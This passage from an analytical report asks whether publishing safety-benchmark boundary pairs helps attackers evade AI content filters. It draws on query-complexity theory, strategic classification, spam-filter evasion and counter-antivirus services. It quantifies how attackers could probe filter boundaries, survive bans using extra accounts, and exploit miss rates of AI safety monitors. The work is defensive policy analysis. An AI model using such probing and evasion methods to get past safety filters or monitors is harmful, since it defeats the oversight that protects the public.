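possible positions of b, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the m queries the filter blocks. A precision of 0.001 requires 1,000 positions.

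| Blocked queries the attacker can afford | Total queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 1 | 999 |
| 0 | No safe search exists |

A moderately strict limit on blocked queries gives little protection. An attacker allowed three blocked queries needs only about twice as many queries in total as one with no limit. The search becomes much harder only when the attacker is allowed one or none. An accurate pair then saves up to 999 queries or makes possible an attack that would otherwise be a gamble. A pair is therefore most useful against systems whose defenders have worked hardest to make queries hard to make or to watch them closely.

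Extra accounts weaken the ban. If each account can survive one blocked query, ten accounts can survive ten in total, so the attacker is back to needing ten queries. Attackers sometimes have many accounts. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, cites Anthropic's report that three competing laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model Claude. A ban makes published pairs more valuable mainly to people who can't easily get new accounts, or whose accounts the operator can link.

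### Attackers who know the boundary and attackers who must learn it

Besides allowing or blocking a request, many filters can send it to human review, ask for more information or tell the user to try again later. Gaikwad treats all of these as withholding a verdict and asks which requests a filter should handle this way. The answer depends on the attacker. A gaming attacker already knows the boundary and wants the filter to accept a request close to it. A learning attacker sends queries to reconstruct the boundary. Publishing a filter's actual verdicts on borderline requests would turn some learning attackers into gaming attackers.

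Suppose a filter can withhold its verdict on 30% of ordinary requests. If it picks them at random, a gaming attacker near the boundary still gets through 70% of the time and can try again after a failure. If it instead picks the requests closest to the boundary, the gaming attacker never gets an acceptance there. But this helps a learning attacker, because every withheld verdict is a sign that the boundary is close.

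Gaikwad measures the learning attacker's work using two quantities. The first, d, is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of filters is. It is the largest number of inputs to which filters in the family can assign every possible combination of verdicts. For linear filters, it is one more than the number of features. The second, ε, is the share of ordinary requests on which the attacker's reconstruction may disagree with the real filter. Ignoring smaller factors, reconstruction takes on the order of d/ε queries in the hardest cases if the filter withholds verdicts at random, and d log(1/ε) if it withholds them near the boundary. At ε = 0.001, the first number is about 100 times the second.

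The d/ε rate is a worst case. The general rate for random withholding is of order

d · θ · log(1/ε) / (1 − α)

where α is the share of verdicts withheld and θ, which lies between 1 and 1/ε, measures how slowly ordinary verdicts rule out the remaining candidate boundaries. When θ is close to 1, ordinary verdicts locate the boundary well by themselves, and the extra information from near-boundary withholding gives almost no advantage. Gaikwad shows that this happens with linear filters when the inputs follow a bell curve or a similar distribution. It also happens with the single threshold, where ten plain verdicts were enough.

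A withheld verdict locates the boundary only to within the width of the zone where the filter withholds verdicts, so an attacker gets the fast rate only if that zone is about as narrow as ε. Stopping a gaming attacker requires a zone at least as wide as the distance they are willing to stay from the boundary. A wide zone can therefore hinder both kinds of attacker, but it also denies many honest users a verdict. In Gaikwad's simulations, withholding verdicts near the boundary stopped every gaming attack, while withholding them at random stopped none. However, the zone reached the 90th percentile of distance from the boundary, so the filter would have withheld its verdict on roughly nine in ten ordinary inputs.

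Gaikwad also tested reconstruction on seven tasks. One used census data to predict income, two used images, and four used text. In each task, the attacker trained a copy of a simple linear classifier on its answers to random queries. Each answer was either a label alone or a label plus the nearest point on the opposite side of the boundary. To bring the copy's disagreement with the target down to 2%, an attacker with only labels needed about 5 times as many queries as one who also received boundary points when classifying sports news and handwritten digits, 40 times as many for types of question, and 200 times as many for film-review sentiment and toxic comments.

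The factor of 200 compares the nearest opposite points with labels from randomly chosen queries. Gaikwad tested a stronger labels-only method on the income task, ActiveThief, which sends the queries its current copy is least certain about.

| Information the attacker gets | Error after 200 queries | Error after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, random queries | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| Labels, ActiveThief's queries | 5.3% | 0.6% |
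| Labels and nearest opposite points | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Choosing queries well recovered a good part of the advantage, though nearest opposite points still had an error three to six times lower.

None of these figures estimates what a boundary benchmark would save an attacker. Gaikwad's nearest opposite points came from the target itself, on demand and with mathematical precision. If the boundary is flat, one such point is in principle enough to work out the whole boundary, because the line from an input to its nearest boundary point meets the boundary at a right angle. A benchmark has a fixed number of pairs, usually written without consulting the filter that someone will later attack, and the twins may not be as close as they could be. In the text experiments, the attacker also used the target's software for converting sentences into numbers, which a real attacker may not have.

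### When hiding a rule harms honest users

The gaming attacker comes from strategic classification, the study of how people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues argue that "secrecy is not a robust solution" because rules leak and people can often infer them from past decisions. They propose designing rules that still work when everyone knows them.

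For instance, suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the model, approval is worth 2 units more to an applicant than rejection, and it costs 1 unit to raise a score by 0.1 through tricks that don't make the applicant more likely to repay. Applicants will therefore raise their scores by up to 0.2 if that gets them a loan. If the bank publishes a threshold of 0.5, unqualified people with scores above 0.3 will get loans. If it publishes 0.7, only qualified people will find it worthwhile to reach the threshold. The bank then lends to exactly the people it wants to, although qualified applicants with scores below 0.7 have to use the tricks to get a loan.

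Suppose the bank keeps the threshold of 0.7 secret. A qualified applicant with a score of 0.6 who guesses that the threshold is 0.65 will raise their score to 0.65 and be rejected. Another qualified applicant with the same score who guesses 0.85 won't try. The bank would have approved both under the open rule.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) proved that this pattern is general. When a firm designs a rule for public use but hides it, everyone whose result changes goes from accepted to rejected. Some of these people are unqualified, so secrecy can also make a rule more accurate. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate with the rule hidden minus the error rate with it public, and shows that this difference is positive if the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the public rule's error rate.

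They also ran a simulation with 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper. Hiding the rule added about 9 percentage points to the error rate when applicants had seen few past decisions, and about 4 points even when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had very little information, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the qualified ones whom the public rule would have approved. People with many contacts on the site could learn from their friends' results, so secrecy harmed those with few contacts most.

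Keeping a rule secret can lead to more mistakes than publishing it, even when the rule changes often. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied people who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. In the worst case, the decision-maker can make 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as with a public rule, where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much weight people give to older rules. At γ = 0.9, that is ten times as many. The decision-maker does worse because it can no longer predict how people will respond.

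The bank's public threshold works because only qualified applicants can manage the last step. With AI filters, attackers are often more willing to make the extra effort than legitimate users are. A nurse with a blocked question about overdoses may give up after one attempt, while a determined attacker may spend days rewording a request. A stricter public filter would then stop the nurse but not the attacker, so the bank example doesn't show that AI companies should publish their filters. Hardt and colleagues accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well.

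Secrecy does harm honest users here too. People who don't know the rules and have no time to learn them by trial and error lose the most, and persistent attackers lose less. A company can reduce that harm by publishing its written policy, which shows what the company intends to allow without revealing where the filter fails to follow the policy.

### From feature vectors to language

The theory's most doubtful part for safety benchmarks is its cost function, which assumes that an input close to the attacker's ideal keeps most of its value. In the threshold example, the pair was useful because the lower request was almost as good as the upper one. In most safety benchmarks, the allowed request in a pair is worthless to an attacker, so a small edit, such as replacing "person" with "Python process" in the XSTest question, has a very high cost in Lowd and Meek's sense.

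Some subjects, such as chemistry and hacking, are closer to the threshold example. A question can ask for slightly more or less detail, and an answer just within the limit may be nearly as useful to an attacker as one just beyond it. Boundary pairs that differ by degree are likely to help attackers more than pairs that replace a human victim with a computer program.

Even then, the labels don't show what the target filter will block, so an attacker has to test the pair on it, which uses up queries the pair was supposed to save. If a filter misses a share q of the forbidden prompts in a benchmark's pairs, and its errors are independent, an attacker who tries them in random order will need 1/q attempts on average to find one that passes. That is about eight attempts at the 12% miss rate of the model that López-Ávila and colleagues trained on boundary pairs, and about 19 at the 5.2% miss rate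 of OpenAI's biology monitoring for GPT-5.6. All but the last would be blocked requests of the kind that lead to a ban, and the prompt that passed might not ask for anything the attacker wanted.

A benchmark with human labels therefore gives an attacker promising prompts to try, but doesn't show which ones will get past a particular filter. The prompts help to the extent that they get through more often than ones the attacker would have written. If the benchmark also included a named system's response to each prompt, the attacker could go straight to the prompts that system failed on, until the system changed.

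The early theory leaves open how long that lasts. Lowd and Meek end their paper by asking whether the knowledge needed to defeat a filter today will be useful tomorrow, and Nelson and colleagues assume that the filter doesn't change during the attack. The threshold example suggests that old information loses its value gradually. Suppose the operator retrains the filter and b moves by at most 0.01 in either direction. The published pair may no longer straddle b, but it narrows the search to a range of 0.02, so the attacker needs five queries instead of ten. The pair could become useless if b moves further, if the attacker targets a different company's filter, or if the operator applies a stricter boundary to the attacker's account than to the one that produced the published results.

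Language also makes the search itself harder. Nelson and colleagues list several practical obstacles in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), a shorter version of their work. The filter's answers may be noisy or only partly visible, the attacker may not know which features the filter uses, and the attacker must turn a point in the space of features back into a real message. The last obstacle is especially serious for language filters because two sentences, unlike two numbers, usually have no midpoint. If attackers can't halve the range with each query, their searches may take much longer than the theory predicts, and ready-made examples would be more useful to them.

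However, attackers rarely need the passing input closest to their original wording. The same request can have thousands of paraphrases, and an attacker may accept any that gets an answer. If a filter wrongly allows one paraphrase in 50, an attacker who knows nothing about the boundary will find one after about 50 independent attempts on average, so a published pair can't save them more than that.

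## The record of spam filtering

Spammers have been trying to get past email filters for more than 20 years. Much of the useful evidence dates from 2002 to 2011. It includes laboratory attacks on working filters, public test collections, an open-source filter whose rules anyone can read, and data from the servers of a large spam network.

### How filters weigh words

The statistical filters of the early 2000s learned from messages that people had already labelled as spam or legitimate. The most popular kind, naive Bayes, treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. It calculates

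log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Here P(wordᵢ | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. Suppose a word appears in 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail (these numbers are invented). It adds log 20, or about 3, to the total. A word that appears in 0.1% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail subtracts about 2.3.

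A maximum entropy filter also adds up word weights, but it learns all the weights together, choosing those that best predict the labels. Both are linear filters, like the ones in Lowd and Meek's theorems.

Spammers first responded by misspelling telltale words or hiding them with formatting tricks. They also began adding "good words", which are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. This is easy for a spammer, because the added words leave the sales pitch intact.

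### The good-word experiment

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much a spammer gains from different kinds of information. They trained two different kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled, and tested both on 10,000 messages from the first week of May 2004. They set each filter to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that partly reflects users' labelling mistakes. They then estimated how many good words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

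| What the spammer uses | Words needed, naive Bayes (queries) | Words needed, maximum entropy (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Common words from public texts | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Words common in public texts but rare in a public spam archive | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Feedback from the filter, shorter search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Feedback from the filter, longer search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

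The public texts were Reuters news articles from 1987, samples of written and spoken British English, and discussion posts from 1992, all unrelated to Hotmail. Even so, comparing them with the spam archive cut the number of words needed by a factor of about eight for one filter and six for the other. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers had already used them so much that they had become a sign of it.

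Feedback from the filter then reduced the number by a further factor of up to four for naive Bayes and up to 17 for maximum entropy. So maximum entropy was the only filter against which live feedback helped much more than public data. It was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% less spam in normal use, but it gave some words very large weights, and a spammer with feedback could find those words.

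The figures for public data also somewhat overstate how well a spammer without feedback would do, since each is the best of four results and the spammer wouldn't know which word list to use. The news articles gave the best list against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where a spammer would have needed 735 words. The reverse was true of the discussion posts.

The first few thousand queries produced most of the improvement. The longer search took 16 to 20 times as many queries and roughly halved the number of words again. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test emails to get 10 million messages through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

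A filter's training data can reveal more about it than general text can. Lowd and Meek point out that anyone with the exact training data and settings of a naive Bayes filter could work out its weights. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge came close to testing this in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters* (2008). They took good words from a public collection of 36,674 emails and trained and tested their filters on messages from the same collection. After they added 500 good words to half of the spam, the share of all spam caught by three ordinary filters fell from over 98% to between 50% and 57%. If the filters still caught the unmodified half as before, they caught only about 2–15% of the modified messages.

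Jorgensen and colleagues also simulated a spammer who knew the training set and exactly which words each filter used. This spammer modified all of the spam, and the same filters caught 3–6% of it. The two tests set the filters' thresholds differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that inside knowledge gave little extra help to a spammer who already had the public collection and was willing to add 500 words.

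Training a filter on public data may therefore make it both better and easier to predict. This applies less directly to AI filters, which don't simply add up a separate weight for each word.

### Retraining against secrecy

Lowd and Meek also tested what happens when the defender responds. They added good words to each spam message until it got through, giving up after 100 words. The naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam with words from the shorter search and 87% less with words from the longer one. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less in both cases.

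They then retrained the filters with modified spam from half of the test messages and attacked them again using the other half. This time the attacks had almost no effect. In the worst of the four cases, the retrained filter blocked 0.15% less spam than the original had blocked before any attack. In the other three, it blocked slightly more.

Retraining achieved this without hiding anything from the spammer, but the test was preliminary and favoured the defender. The second attack used the same word lists as the first, and the simulated spammer didn't search for new words. Lowd and Meek also chose how much weight to give the new examples based on what worked best on test data. They write that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

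Jorgensen and colleagues confirmed both the benefit and the limitation of retraining. In their test, half of the spam contained 500 added good words. After retraining on spam with just ten added good words, the ordinary filters caught about 30% more of all the spam in the test. But they warned that this works only if later spam contains the same good words. They also built a filter that judged suspicious words separately from good ones, so that the good words couldn't cancel out the evidence of spam. Without retraining on modified messages, the share of spam this filter caught fell only from 96.3% to 92.7% when spammers added 500 good words.

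Delayed feedback can make spam filters perform worse even without a deliberate attack. Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, reports a test in which filters learned the correct label of each message only after classifying about 1,000 more. On a public English collection, the error measure for the three best filters was three to four times as high as when they learned each label immediately. On one person's private mail, seven of the nine filters did worse with delayed labels, but two, including one of those three, did slightly better.

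Defenders who retrain quickly also have to check the new data, because spammers write some of it and can use it to corrupt the filter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed that someone who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, misclassify so much legitimate mail that most users would gain nothing from using the filter. In a small test, checking each message's effect on accuracy before training on it stopped this attack, but not a narrower one aimed at blocking a particular email.

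Secrecy about individual verdicts can still help. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) recommends regular retraining and cutting off the signals that tell spammers whether a message arrived, such as delivery errors and remotely loaded images. Without such signals, the spammer in Lowd and Meek's experiment would have needed well over 100 words instead of as few as 9 or 29. But it's difficult to deny feedback to a spammer who can open an account with the same mail provider and send test messages to it. Lowd and Meek also considered giving inconsistent verdicts, but a spammer could often overcome this by sending more test messages, and the filter would make more mistakes on ordinary mail.

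### One filter or many

A list of good words that gets spam past one recipient's filter may fail against another's. In 2002, Paul Graham, who popularised Bayesian spam filters, argued that adding good words to spam would therefore not work, because the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and the vocabulary of their job, which a spammer can't easily guess.

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu (2004) added common English words to a short spam message and tested it on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They trained both filters on the same 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages, although CRM114 learned only from those it got wrong. They made 1,000 versions of the spam message for each number of added words. With 100 words added, SpamBayes classified 943 versions as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. CRM114 caught every version, even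 with 400 words added.

The contrast is striking, but it comes from one spam message and two filters. Critics also objected that the message had very little of the header information filters normally use. Graham-Cumming's review overstates the result when it says that 50 common words were enough to get past SpamBayes. At 50 words, SpamBayes marked 984 versions as "unsure" and none as legitimate.

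Wittel and Wu conclude that spammers have an easier time when a whole organisation uses the same filter. Graham-Cumming had to send 10,000 messages to a single user to find a small set of words that reliably got spam through. Nobody would do that to reach one inbox, but the effort per recipient becomes trivial if a million people share the filter. A widely used chatbot is closer to the shared filter, except where its operator applies different boundaries to different accounts.

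### Did the attacks work outside the laboratory?

Companies disagreed about this, mostly in line with what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said that added words defeated Bayesian ones. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said that such tricks had little or no success. Graham-Cumming, who worked on a Bayesian filter, reviewed the published experiments and concluded that the attacks were real but either impractical or beatable. Adding random words got only 0.04% of his test messages delivered. He also devised a new attack on the training process, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 more spam messages through.

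The broader record mostly supports him. Cormack compared results on mail from the same two people in successive years and found the new mail no harder to filter, even though the amount of spam had grown by about half for one person and tripled for the other. Both the best and the typical filters had improved. Cormack concluded that spammers "have not defeated content-based filters".

Good-word attacks may still have worked despite these results. Cormack's filters could adapt quickly because they received correct labels throughout the main test, whereas real users report mistakes late or not at all. The results are also averages over all spam, which can hide the success of a small group of skilled senders. A mail provider can tolerate a few successful spam messages, but the same success rate would matter far more for requests about biological weapons.

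### Public and private test collections

Cormack's results came from the spam track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their systems on shared data. In 2005 the track's organisers faced a choice between public and private data, mainly because few people will publish their own email. Realistic collections therefore have to stay private, and public ones are somewhat artificial.

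*TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) describes tests of spam filters on both public and private collections of email. The public collection has 92,189 messages. Its legitimate mail comes mostly from employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, and had been released by a US regulator. The organisers added recent spam and altered it to look as if Enron's server had received it. Three individuals supplied the private collections, which have 226,293 messages in total. Participants handed over their filters, and the owners of the mail ran the tests.

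Cormack and Lynam had expected the public collection to give very different results. In a preliminary analysis, it differed from the private collections no more than they differed from one another. Participants had submitted their filters before they received the public collection, so nobody had been able to train on it. The result therefore shows that a public test can be realistic the first time people use it, but not how long it stays realistic. The organisers suggested another round of blind testing before releasing the collection more widely.

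TREC now offers the 2005 collection as a free download, but users must agree not to disclose information that would make it less useful for testing. Defenders clearly benefited from the release. Nelson and colleagues used the 2005 collection to find the weakness in SpamBayes and test ways of fixing it, and Jorgensen and colleagues used the 2006 collection to build their more resistant filter. Their experiment also shows how a spammer could have used the same data, but it was a simulation and isn't evidence that spammers did so.

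### SpamAssassin's open rules

SpamAssassin is a harder test of openness because the filter itself is open source. Each of its rules checks for a feature of spam, such as a disguised drug name or a malformed header, and adds points to a message's score when it finds one. By default, SpamAssassin marks a message as spam when its score reaches about five. The project publishes both the rules and their points, so anyone can calculate how much the rules would add to a message's score.

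SpamAssassin's developers have disagreed about how much publishing their rules helps spammers. In SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, Loren Wilton estimates that a rule posted on the users' mailing list usually loses about 80% of its effectiveness within 16 hours and is almost useless within a week. Wilton saw no such effect from rules that people could download, or from detailed discussion of how a rule worked. This is one practitioner's impression, but the reason may be that spammers notice a single posted rule more easily than one among the hundreds in a release. If so, publicising one specific failure would help attackers more than putting the same example in a large dataset.

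Some public rules lasted much longer. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), on jmason.ie, describes one that matched no legitimate mail and 17.5% of a spam collection from January 2004 to May 2005. The author chose it to show that very successful rules can last, so it isn't typical.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages collected since 1998. The new rules in each release generally matched less spam after the release date. For example, the share of spam with one kind of invalid message identifier fell from 23% to 1% after a rule for it appeared. Other techniques became more common despite detection, such as illegal characters in the subject line, which rose from 1% of spam to 5%.

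Guerra and colleagues attribute the general decline to spammers noticing that filters had detected their tricks. That is probably part of the explanation, but publishing the rules need not have caused the decline. Spammers can react to a filter blocking their mail without reading its rules. Developers also write rules for whatever spam is common at the time, and the common types would change anyway. Every release except the oldest performed best on spam from the year before it came out.

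After some open-source projects began sharing fingerprints of known spam, spammers started adding text that changed their messages' fingerprints. SpamAssassin's developers assumed that the open projects had provoked this. According to SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*, they later saw a spamming program's documentation, which identified the real target as a secret system at AOL, then a large mail provider. Spammers had apparently worked out how to evade it by trial and error, possibly with test accounts.

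The same page argues that many spammers adapt slowly even when they could read the rules. Most use software that someone else wrote, so a fix can take months to reach them, and some keep using old versions for years. Guerra and colleagues also found a mixture of old and new spam. In 2010, the newest filter release was the best detector for about 60% of spam, and older releases were better for the rest.

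SpamAssassin dealt with the openness of its rules mainly by updating them quickly. For a time, an automated system extracted new rules from its spam traps every four hours, well within Wilton's 16-hour estimate, but SpamAssassin has since discontinued that system.

The clearest example in the spam record of attackers practising against a public filter comes from Cutwail, a network of infected computers that sent 87.7 billion emails in under four weeks in 2010. *The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, 2011) examined 16 of its servers. Each control server ran its own copy of SpamAssassin, which automatically checked every new message template so that the sender could revise it until it passed. Spammers could therefore run unlimited tests that no defender could see, much as malware writers do with private scanning services.

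It is harder to tell how much testing messages against a private copy of SpamAssassin helped Cutwail's spam get through. Mail servers accepted about 30% of Cutwail's attempted deliveries, but most failures had nothing to do with content, and the records don't show how many accepted messages reached an inbox. Recipients also had defences that a private copy couldn't reproduce, such as blocklists, which had identified about three-quarters of the infected computers within six hours of their coming online.

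Another of those defences was a learning component that each installation trained on its own users' mail. In the 2005 TREC tests, SpamAssassin with its standard settings missed 39.5% of the spam in the public collection and blocked 0.06% of legitimate mail. Its learning component, running alone and corrected after each message, missed 1.3% of the spam and blocked 0.25% of legitimate mail. The tests excluded online blocklists, which put the standard version at a disadvantage. But a spammer who had tuned a message to pass the public rules would still have faced different learned word weights at each installation.

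## The record of malware detection

Cutwail's operators could test their spam against SpamAssassin in private because SpamAssassin was free software. Most antivirus products are commercial and closed, so malware writers paid for similar testing. Court cases and police operations have revealed a good deal about what they bought. During the same years, security companies and researchers released large collections of malware data, which are the closest parallel to publishing a safety benchmark.

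### How antivirus products judge a file

A signature is a pattern, such as a distinctive sequence of bytes, that identifies a known piece of malware. Signatures rarely flag harmless files, but a malware writer can evade one by changing the file. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) explains that antivirus products also use heuristics (general rules about suspicious features) and machine learning to catch new malware and altered versions of old malware.

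A learned malware classifier works much like an AI safety classifier. Joyce and colleagues built a malware classifier that turns each Windows file into 2,568 numbers describing its size, structure, text and digital signature, then combines them into a score using a series of 500 decision trees. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless files, it caught 94.48% of the malware in its test set. Many real uses need a classifier to flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless files.

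Signatures and classifiers of this kind examine a file without running it. Behaviour monitoring watches a running program for actions such as encrypting hundreds of documents in a minute. Malware writers can change a file's appearance without changing what it does, so behaviour monitoring may catch a file that passed every earlier check. This is one reason to be careful with results from VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through many antivirus scanners at once. VirusTotal advises against using those results to compare products, because the products may have other ways of detecting malware.

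Checks on a file's appearance still matter a lot. According to Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about cybercrime, nearly all malware used to steal data needs to be disguised at some point. Criminals would be unlikely to keep paying for disguises if behaviour monitoring caught all malware anyway.

### What malware writers paid for

At first, malware writers tested their work on free public scanners. In *Quality and assurance in malware attacks*, the blogger ddanchev (2008) describes a malware program called Shark that could submit each new version of itself to VirusTotal to confirm that few products detected it. But the public scanners also reported the files to antivirus companies.

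Counter-antivirus services ran a customer's file through many antivirus products without sharing the results with the companies that made them. Krebs on Security's *Virus Scanners for Virus Authors* (2009) described two, which accepted only virtual currencies. NetWitness (2010), a security company, found one that charged $25 a month or 15 cents a scan, with each scan covering several products. At 15 cents a scan, the 3,083 queries in Lowd and Meek's shorter attack on a spam filter would have cost about $460.

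Some services also sold alerts, rescanning a customer's file periodically and sending a message when another product began to detect it (Krebs on Security, 2010). The trade in "crypting", or disguising malware from antivirus programs, has a similar arrangement. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future, whom Sims quotes, says established sellers keep adjusting a customer's malware as products begin to detect it. Customers evidently expect malware that passes a test to go undetected only for a while.

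The best-documented service is Scan4you, which operated from at least 2009 until 2016 and had thousands of users. A US court sentenced its operator, Ruslans Bondars, to 14 years in prison in 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes two Scan4you customers. One tested malware that criminals later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from US shops, which cost one retailer about $292 million. The other developed Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers and caused over $500 million in fraud losses. Citadel's developer built Scan4you into the toolkit so that Citadel users could test their files without visiting the Scan4you website.

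These cases show that people responsible for very damaging malware considered private testing worth buying, but not how much of the damage depended on it. Without it, each customer might have found another way to test, or released slightly less effective malware and still stolen a lot.

### The seizure of AVCheck

On 27 May 2025, US, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four domains and a server belonging to a group that sold counter-antivirus and crypting services together. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* identifies the counter-antivirus service as AVCheck, one of the largest of its kind, and the related crypting services as Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru.

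The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that undercover investigators bought services from the sites and confirmed that the services were designed for crime. Court documents allege that email addresses and other data linked the services to known ransomware groups. Douglas Williams of the FBI's Houston office said that criminals use counter-antivirus services to "refine their weapons against the world's toughest security systems". The Netherlands Police said the services play a "vital facilitating role" in cybercrime, and that suspects in Operation Endgame, a wider international campaign against malware, commonly used them.

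The Dutch police also set up a fake login page to warn AVCheck's users. Investigators obtained the service's database as well, according to Arghire's *Counter Antivirus Service AVCheck Shut Down by Law Enforcement*. This shows a weakness in paying for secrecy, because customers who hid their tests from antivirus companies still left a record with AVCheck. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Dutch authorities arrested a man suspected of running the service.

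The police and prosecutors had an interest in presenting AVCheck as important, and they didn't estimate in their statements how much harder its closure made it to evade antivirus products. The effect may have been modest, because eSentire's *Operation Endgame disrupts AVCheck forces threat actors to seek alternatives* reports that the security company saw criminals move to similar services. The move is also further evidence that they wanted what AVCheck sold.

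### Tests that inform the defence

VirusTotal offers much of the same information as a counter-antivirus service, and it is free for non-commercial use. VirusTotal's *How it works* says that more than 70 antivirus scanners and website blocklists check submissions. VirusTotal shares the results with the companies that provide these tools, and the companies use the results to improve their products. It may also share submitted files with paying customers, including security researchers. A malware writer who tests a file there learns which scanners miss it, but also gives defenders a chance to study it before the attack.

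*Operation Endgame*, from the German technology site heise, calls AVCheck a "dark counterpart" to VirusTotal. The two differ mainly in who finds out about the test. VirusTotal has a private service for customers who don't want to share their files, but according to VirusTotal (2021), this service provides no antivirus verdicts.

Sharing detection information seems to hinder criminals. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) says security products and platforms such as VirusTotal now share it faster than ever, and that some criminals are turning to crypting services as a result. Its advisory doesn't quantify the effect.

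The data behind EMBER2024 give a partial picture of how antivirus products come to detect malware they first missed. Joyce and colleagues collected VirusTotal's results for files within 24 hours of their first submission, and again at least 90 days after submission. Over 64 weeks, they found 6,315 malicious files, about 100 a week, that no scanner had detected at first but that at least five unrelated products detected later.

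The dataset doesn't show that the products always catch up. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it in the later scan, because they had no other way to judge millions of files. Malware that still evaded every product would therefore be labelled harmless. And more than 60 products might still miss a file that five detect.

### SOREL-20M

The first EMBER dataset, released in 2018, gave researchers a common test for malware classifiers. It contained descriptions of about a million files but not the files themselves. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) argued that EMBER was too easy and too small. A basic classifier already had an AUC above 0.999, and companies trained their own models on tens or hundreds of millions of files.

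Their replacement came from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs. It covers 19,724,997 Windows files, about half of them malicious, and includes 9,919,251 actual malware files that Sophos altered so they wouldn't run. It also includes labels, ten trained models, and the number of scanners that flagged each malicious file. Sophos left out the harmless files because other companies might own the rights to them. Sophos AI's *Sophos/ReversingLabs 20 Million malware detection dataset* lists the collection for download without an account, although terms of use apply.

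Sophos AI released ten million disarmed malware files, which sounds much riskier than releasing a list of borderline prompts. Its *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* accepts that a skilled attacker might learn techniques from the files or reuse parts of them. But it argues that getting a disarmed file to work again would take knowledge, skill and time, and that attackers had other sources that were "easier, faster and more cost effective". In a separate statement, Sophos also said that attackers had "less expensive options".

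The age of the files supports this argument. Sophos and ReversingLabs collected them between January 2017 and April 2019, at least 20 months before the release. Sophos expected antivirus products to recognise most of the files, and expected the servers the malware relied on to no longer exist. It also published an identifying code for each original file, which let other companies add any they had missed.

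The argument is sensible, but Sophos made it on the day of the release, so it was a prediction. It also concerns only attackers who want to reuse malware. Attackers who want to disguise their own would be more interested in the trained models, which can classify any file, and Sophos's answer about misuse didn't discuss those models.

### EMBER2024 and its challenge set

EMBER2024 covers 3,238,315 files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. Joyce and colleagues wanted to replace older datasets that no longer represented current malware. They released descriptions and labels of the files, along with 14 trained models. They did not release the files themselves, but their code lets anyone with suitable access to VirusTotal download them.

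They also put the 6,315 initially undetected files into a separate "challenge set" to test classifiers on malware that is difficult to detect. This set is the part of the malware record that most resembles a boundary benchmark, since it consists entirely of hard cases. But the challenge files had passed every scanner on VirusTotal, whereas a typical boundary pair records only its authors' judgement. Publishing such a list on the day the files appeared would have helped attackers a lot.

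Joyce and colleagues published their list of malicious files in 2025, after at least five antivirus products could detect each file and about six months after the most recent files had appeared. They waited mainly to obtain reliable labels, but the delay also gave antivirus companies time to respond before researchers received the list. They didn't say which products had detected which files.

The challenge set was much harder than the ordinary test. Joyce and colleagues measured this with PR AUC, which is roughly the share of flagged files that are malicious, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the malware. A perfect classifier scores 1, while random guessing scores about the share of malware in the test, so scores fall when malware is rare.

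| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Share of all files tested | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families absent from the training data | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
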